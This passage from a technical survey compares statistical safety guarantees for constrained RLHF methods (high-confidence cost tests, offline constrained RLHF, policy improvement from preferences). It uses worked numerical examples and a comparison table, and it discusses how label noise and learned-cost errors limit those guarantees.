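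The number of judgements required is a serious obstacle. In the language model test, each round used 1,024 runs to estimate the margin and 512 pairs for the comparisons, with 256 simulated evaluators for each question. Over 300 rounds, that comes to about 157 million judgements to train eight parameters. In theory, the number required to get within ε of the best policy grows as 1/ε⁸, so halving ε multiplies it by 256. For policies with many parameters, a second term that grows with the fifth power of the number of parameters soon dominates.

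Even these experiments fall far short of the proof's requirements. In the artificial problem, the starting margins were between 0.26 and 0.52. With 2,048 runs per round, the proof's formula would subtract an allowance of more than 40 from each margin, and the method could not take any steps. The experiments must have used much smaller allowances, so they support the general approach but do not test the guarantee.

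The guarantee also assumes that evaluators' answers follow a known formula. Suppose nine runs in ten have a margin of 0.5 and the tenth has a margin of −5. The average is −0.05, so the policy is infeasible. If 20% of the answers are reversed at random and the method doesn't account for this, the estimates become 0.30 and −1.36, which average 0.13. The policy now looks feasible, and adding evaluators would only increase the statistical confidence in the wrong figure. Bias can also make an infeasible policy look feasible if most evaluators call a dangerous run acceptable.

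### Testing a policy against a learned cost

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a final test to Safe RLHF, which uses separate reward and cost models for help and harm. The method splits the prompts into two parts. It trains the policy on one part, using a deliberately strict cost limit to make the policy more likely to pass the test, and runs the test on the other. If an upper confidence limit on the policy's average cost is at or below the threshold, the method returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

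For example, suppose the threshold is zero and the policy's responses to 1,000 test prompts have an average cost of −0.1 with a standard deviation of 3. The upper limit at 90% confidence is −0.1 + 1.28 × 3/√1,000, or about 0.02, so the policy fails. With the same average and standard deviation over 4,000 prompts, the upper limit is about −0.04, so the policy passes.

The guarantee covers chance variation in the test prompts and responses. It assumes that the average cost is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples, and that people will use similar prompts after release. It does not account for wrong labels, because the test uses the learned cost model to measure cost. If annotators overlooked a kind of harm, the model gives it a low cost and the test will probably miss it.

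The threshold is also a problem, because Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on comparisons, without Safe RLHF's safe and unsafe labels. The zero point of the learned cost is therefore arbitrary, and whether a policy passes can depend on where that point falls.

In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, the method never returned a policy that exceeded the threshold. This agrees with the theory, although 30 successes are also compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%. The trials also used learned costs to measure safety, so they could not reveal errors in the cost model.

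### Allowing for errors in the learned scores

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) gives a guarantee that accounts for noise in the comparisons. Two groups of people compare the same pairs of responses. The policy should score as well as possible with the first group while keeping its average score with the second above a minimum. The second group's labels could also represent safety.

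The method estimates both scores from a fixed set of comparisons and calculates a limit ε on the error of the second score. It then raises the required minimum by ε. If the true average must be at least 1 and ε is 0.2, the estimated average must reach 1.2. The method chooses a multiplier, which sets the weight of the second score, by repeatedly halving the range of possible values and always keeping an upper end that satisfies the stricter requirement. If it cannot find a policy that exceeds the stricter minimum, it returns none.

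The probability in this guarantee covers the random choice of comparisons and the noise in people's answers, so it includes a source of error that the test on learned costs does not account for. But the guarantee requires strong assumptions. The answers must follow the Bradley–Terry model, the true score must be a weighted sum of known features of the response, and the comparisons must vary enough to identify the weights. Under these conditions, halving ε takes about four times as many comparisons.

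Latham and Moharrami recognise that comparisons do not fix the zero point, so the minimum needs a scale calibrated by other means. They point out that requiring a given improvement over the original policy avoids this problem, because the arbitrary constant cancels.

The paper tests a less strict version of the method on about 74,000 comparisons of language model responses. The average shortfall from the minimum fell from 0.24 to 0.0006 on the training data and to zero on the test data, but these figures use the estimated scores. The cautious version would probably have refused, because the fitted weights were so large (norm about 116) that the paper's basic formula would set ε at its maximum of 232, while the average scores differed by only a fraction of a point.

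### Guaranteeing an improvement

An older approach is also based on comparing a new policy with the current one. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, describes a method for recorded data in which the user chooses a lowest acceptable performance and a confidence level δ. The probability that the method returns a policy below that performance is at most δ.

*High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) extends the idea to tasks where the true reward is unknown and only preference data are available. The user chooses a starting policy, and the method returns a policy with lower true performance with probability at most δ. Experiments in the Safety Gymnasium benchmark supported this guarantee.

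A guarantee about true performance is more useful than one about a learned score, but it has to assume some link between annotators' answers and the true reward. It also only ensures that the new policy performs no worse than the starting one, so a cart that already drives at 3 m/s could keep doing so. If performance combines speed and safety in a single number, a policy could improve overall while becoming more dangerous.

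*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts with a safe policy, uses it to collect data, and splits the data at random. One part is used to improve the policy and the other to calibrate it against a chosen level of risk.

### Comparison with a hard constraint at every step

The methods differ in what they guarantee and in which errors they allow for:

| Source | What the guarantee covers | What the probability covers | What it assumes about labels |
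|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safety Curation* | Share of unsafe runs in the training data | Random choice of runs for safety labels | Safety labels are correct; comparisons can be wrong in any way |
| Chen and colleagues | Average safety of every policy run in training | Sampled runs, random policy changes and evaluators' answers | Answers follow a known formula |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Average learned cost of the returned policy | Test prompts and responses | The learned cost is correct |
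| Latham and Moharrami | Average true score of the returned policy | Recorded comparisons and people's answers | Bradley–Terry answers and a score built from known features |
| Tse and colleagues | True performance compared with the starting policy | Which policy the method returns from preference data | Answers are linked to the true reward |

None of these guarantees rules out a violation on a particular run. A smaller δ makes a guarantee more likely to be true, but does not extend it to every run.

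Testing for very rare failures also takes an impractical number of runs. To show with 90% confidence that the cart breaks a limit on fewer than one run in a million, designers would need about 2.3 million runs without a violation. A safety filter based on stopping distance doesn't need these runs because it rules out the violation by calculation.

The filter's guarantee depends on its braking figure, which engineers can measure. But nobody can check the safety labels for a danger that every annotator missed without already knowing that the danger exists.
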